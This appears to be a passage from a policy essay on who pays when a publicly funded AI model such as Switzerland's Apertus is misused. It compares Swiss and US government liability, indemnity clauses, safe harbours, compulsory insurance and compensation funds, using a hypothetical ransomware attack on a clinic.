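An agency that writes binding test rules for its own officials is more exposed to lawsuits if they ignore those rules. It runs little extra risk if they follow them, and the threat of a lawsuit gives them an incentive to do so, which a rule that binds only the developer wouldn't. Legal risk is therefore a poor reason to weaken a release gate by writing vague guidance instead, though a lawyer might advise it.

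If a minister or agency head may waive a failed test for stated policy reasons, the waiver is probably a protected decision. The written reasons are therefore important, because a patient harmed by the model may be unable to challenge them in court. A funder that wants its officials to be answerable for the most serious failures could prohibit waivers for the tests that cover those failures and allow them for others.

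A patient who proves that an official broke a mandatory rule still has to show that a private person would be liable in the same situation, and the criminal's choice between models remains a problem. The Act also excludes injuries suffered abroad, so a patient in a German clinic could not use it to sue over an American release.

### Who would answer for Apertus

In Switzerland the main defendants would be ETH Zurich and EPFL. Both are federal institutions with their own legal personality, and CSCS is part of ETH Zurich. Under the Swiss law on government liability, a body that carries out a federal task outside the central administration must pay for damage that its staff unlawfully cause in that work, even if no individual was at fault. The federal government pays whatever the body can't. Injured people can't sue individual staff members.

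This is more generous than American law, but the word "unlawfully" limits liability. Physical injury normally counts as unlawful, but a patient who complains that the universities failed to test for something has to identify a legal duty to do so. A court would also have to decide whether publishing a model is part of the universities' public task, and whether the criminal's act was serious enough to break the chain of causation.

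The ETH Board would be a less likely defendant because it funded and oversaw the universities but did not build the model. Spiez Laboratory and the Cyber-Defence Campus belong to the central administration, so the federal government would be directly liable if either carelessly approved something dangerous. Swisscom would be responsible for the service it sells.

The universities have also tried to pass the cost of claims to users. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Apertus LLM Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), version 1.0, requires anyone who uses the model to "indemnify, defend, and hold harmless ETH Zurich and EPFL" against other people's claims arising from that use. This means that if someone sues the universities because of what a user did with Apertus, the user must pay for the defence and any compensation. Version 1.5 has a separate use policy, according to the Swiss AI Initiative, which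 may or may not contain a similar clause.

A patient can still sue the universities despite the clause, because the patient never agreed to it. The clause only lets the universities try to recover the money afterwards. In the ransomware case, they might have a claim against the programmer who downloaded the official model, but probably not against the criminal who took a reposted copy without accepting the policy. Neither of them has the money to pay such a claim anyway.

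Careful users bear most of the burden because the clause has no exception for faults that the universities caused. A small clinic using Apertus as intended could in theory have to pay for a mistake in the training. A fairer clause would cover only misuse. Apertus.ai comes closer to this. The company sells access to the model and states in *Models & deployment modes* that it has no connection with the Swiss developers. Its *Terms of Service* require customers to cover claims from unlawful use or breach of the terms, unless they can prove they used the service properly. The company also accepts unlimited liability for personal injury.

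### Legal protection, insurance or a compensation fund

A government could protect developers from claims if they had tested a model properly, an arrangement often called a safe harbour. Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that private bodies, authorised by the government, certify developers who choose to take part. Certification would protect these developers from liability when customers misuse their models. This would directly affect what victims can recover, unlike the Manhattan Institute's proposed protection from competition law.

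A safe harbour would give a small university some certainty and a strong reason to complete the required tests. But it would give no reason to do more than the minimum, even after attackers had found a better method. It would also leave the patient with no compensation from the developer. In the EU, a national safe harbour could cover only fault claims, not claims under the new directive, which forbids countries to limit or cap a manufacturer's liability.

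If a country does decide to protect developers from liability, the protection should cover only risks that independent testers examined. A developer should lose it if it hid a test result or failed to warn people about a fault it discovered later.

Compulsory insurance deals with a defendant that is liable but can't pay. The Supreme Court noted in *Orleans* that public liability insurance for grantees is a matter of contract or choice, so a funder could require it in the grant agreement. Suppose an insurer covers the national model for up to $50 million and estimates a 0.5 per cent chance each year of a claim for the full amount. The expected loss is $250,000 a year. If the insurer charges one and a half times that, five years of cover would cost $1.875 million, or about 16 per cent of the $12 million cost of the training run.

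If good tests halved the risk and the insurer cut its premium to match, the developer would save about $940,000 over five years, most of the $1.06 million cost of the first round of tests. But no insurer has enough past claims to estimate such a small probability reliably, and people will still have copies of the model after the policy ends. Insurers might also exclude the largest attacks.

Insurance doesn't help the patient if nobody is legally responsible, because the insurer pays only when the developer would have had to. Insurance is most useful for companies that sell products built on public models. The Swiss universities need it less, since the federal government already backs them financially.

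A compensation fund could pay victims without requiring them to win a lawsuit. In 1986, after a wave of lawsuits against vaccine makers, the US Congress created a fund for people injured by certain vaccines. The money comes from a tax on each dose of 75 cents per disease the vaccine prevents. The programme can handle many claims fairly easily, because doctors have a list of recognised injuries and know which vaccine the patient received.

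AI injuries are much harder to recognise. The patient may know that ransomware locked the clinic's computers without knowing whether the criminal used AI, let alone a derivative of the national model. If the fund demanded firm proof, it would reject many of the people a court would reject, but paying everyone hurt by a cyberattack would make it a general scheme for victims of crime. A reasonable compromise would be to pay when independent investigators think a public model probably contributed, even if another model might have done the same.

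The new directive allows EU countries to set up funds, preferably not financed by public revenue, for people who can't get compensation for injuries from defective products. A fund for public models might have to use public revenue anyway. If each funder contributed 2 per cent of the training cost, the imagined national model would bring in $240,000. Covering a single claim of $2 million would take contributions from nine such models. A levy on companies that sell access to public models could add more, but a new fund would need a government guarantee for its first large claim.

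| Remedy | Does the patient in the ransomware case get paid? | Effect on testing |
|---|---|---|
| Safe harbour | Not by a developer that tested properly | Rewards the required tests, but nothing beyond them |
| Compulsory insurance | Only if an insured party is liable | Rewards better tests if insurers can price the risk |
| Compensation fund | Yes, if investigators link the attack to the model | None, unless the fund can recover money from careless developers |

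For harm caused by publicly funded models, a compensation fund has the strongest case for priority. The public chose to release a model it couldn't recall and shares in the benefits, so it seems unfair to leave the whole loss with the few people who are badly hurt. The fund should be able to recover its payments from a developer, host or modifier that was careless, because otherwise taxpayers would subsidise bad testing. Commercial companies that build on the model should still carry their own insurance, so that the fund pays only for injuries nobody else will cover.
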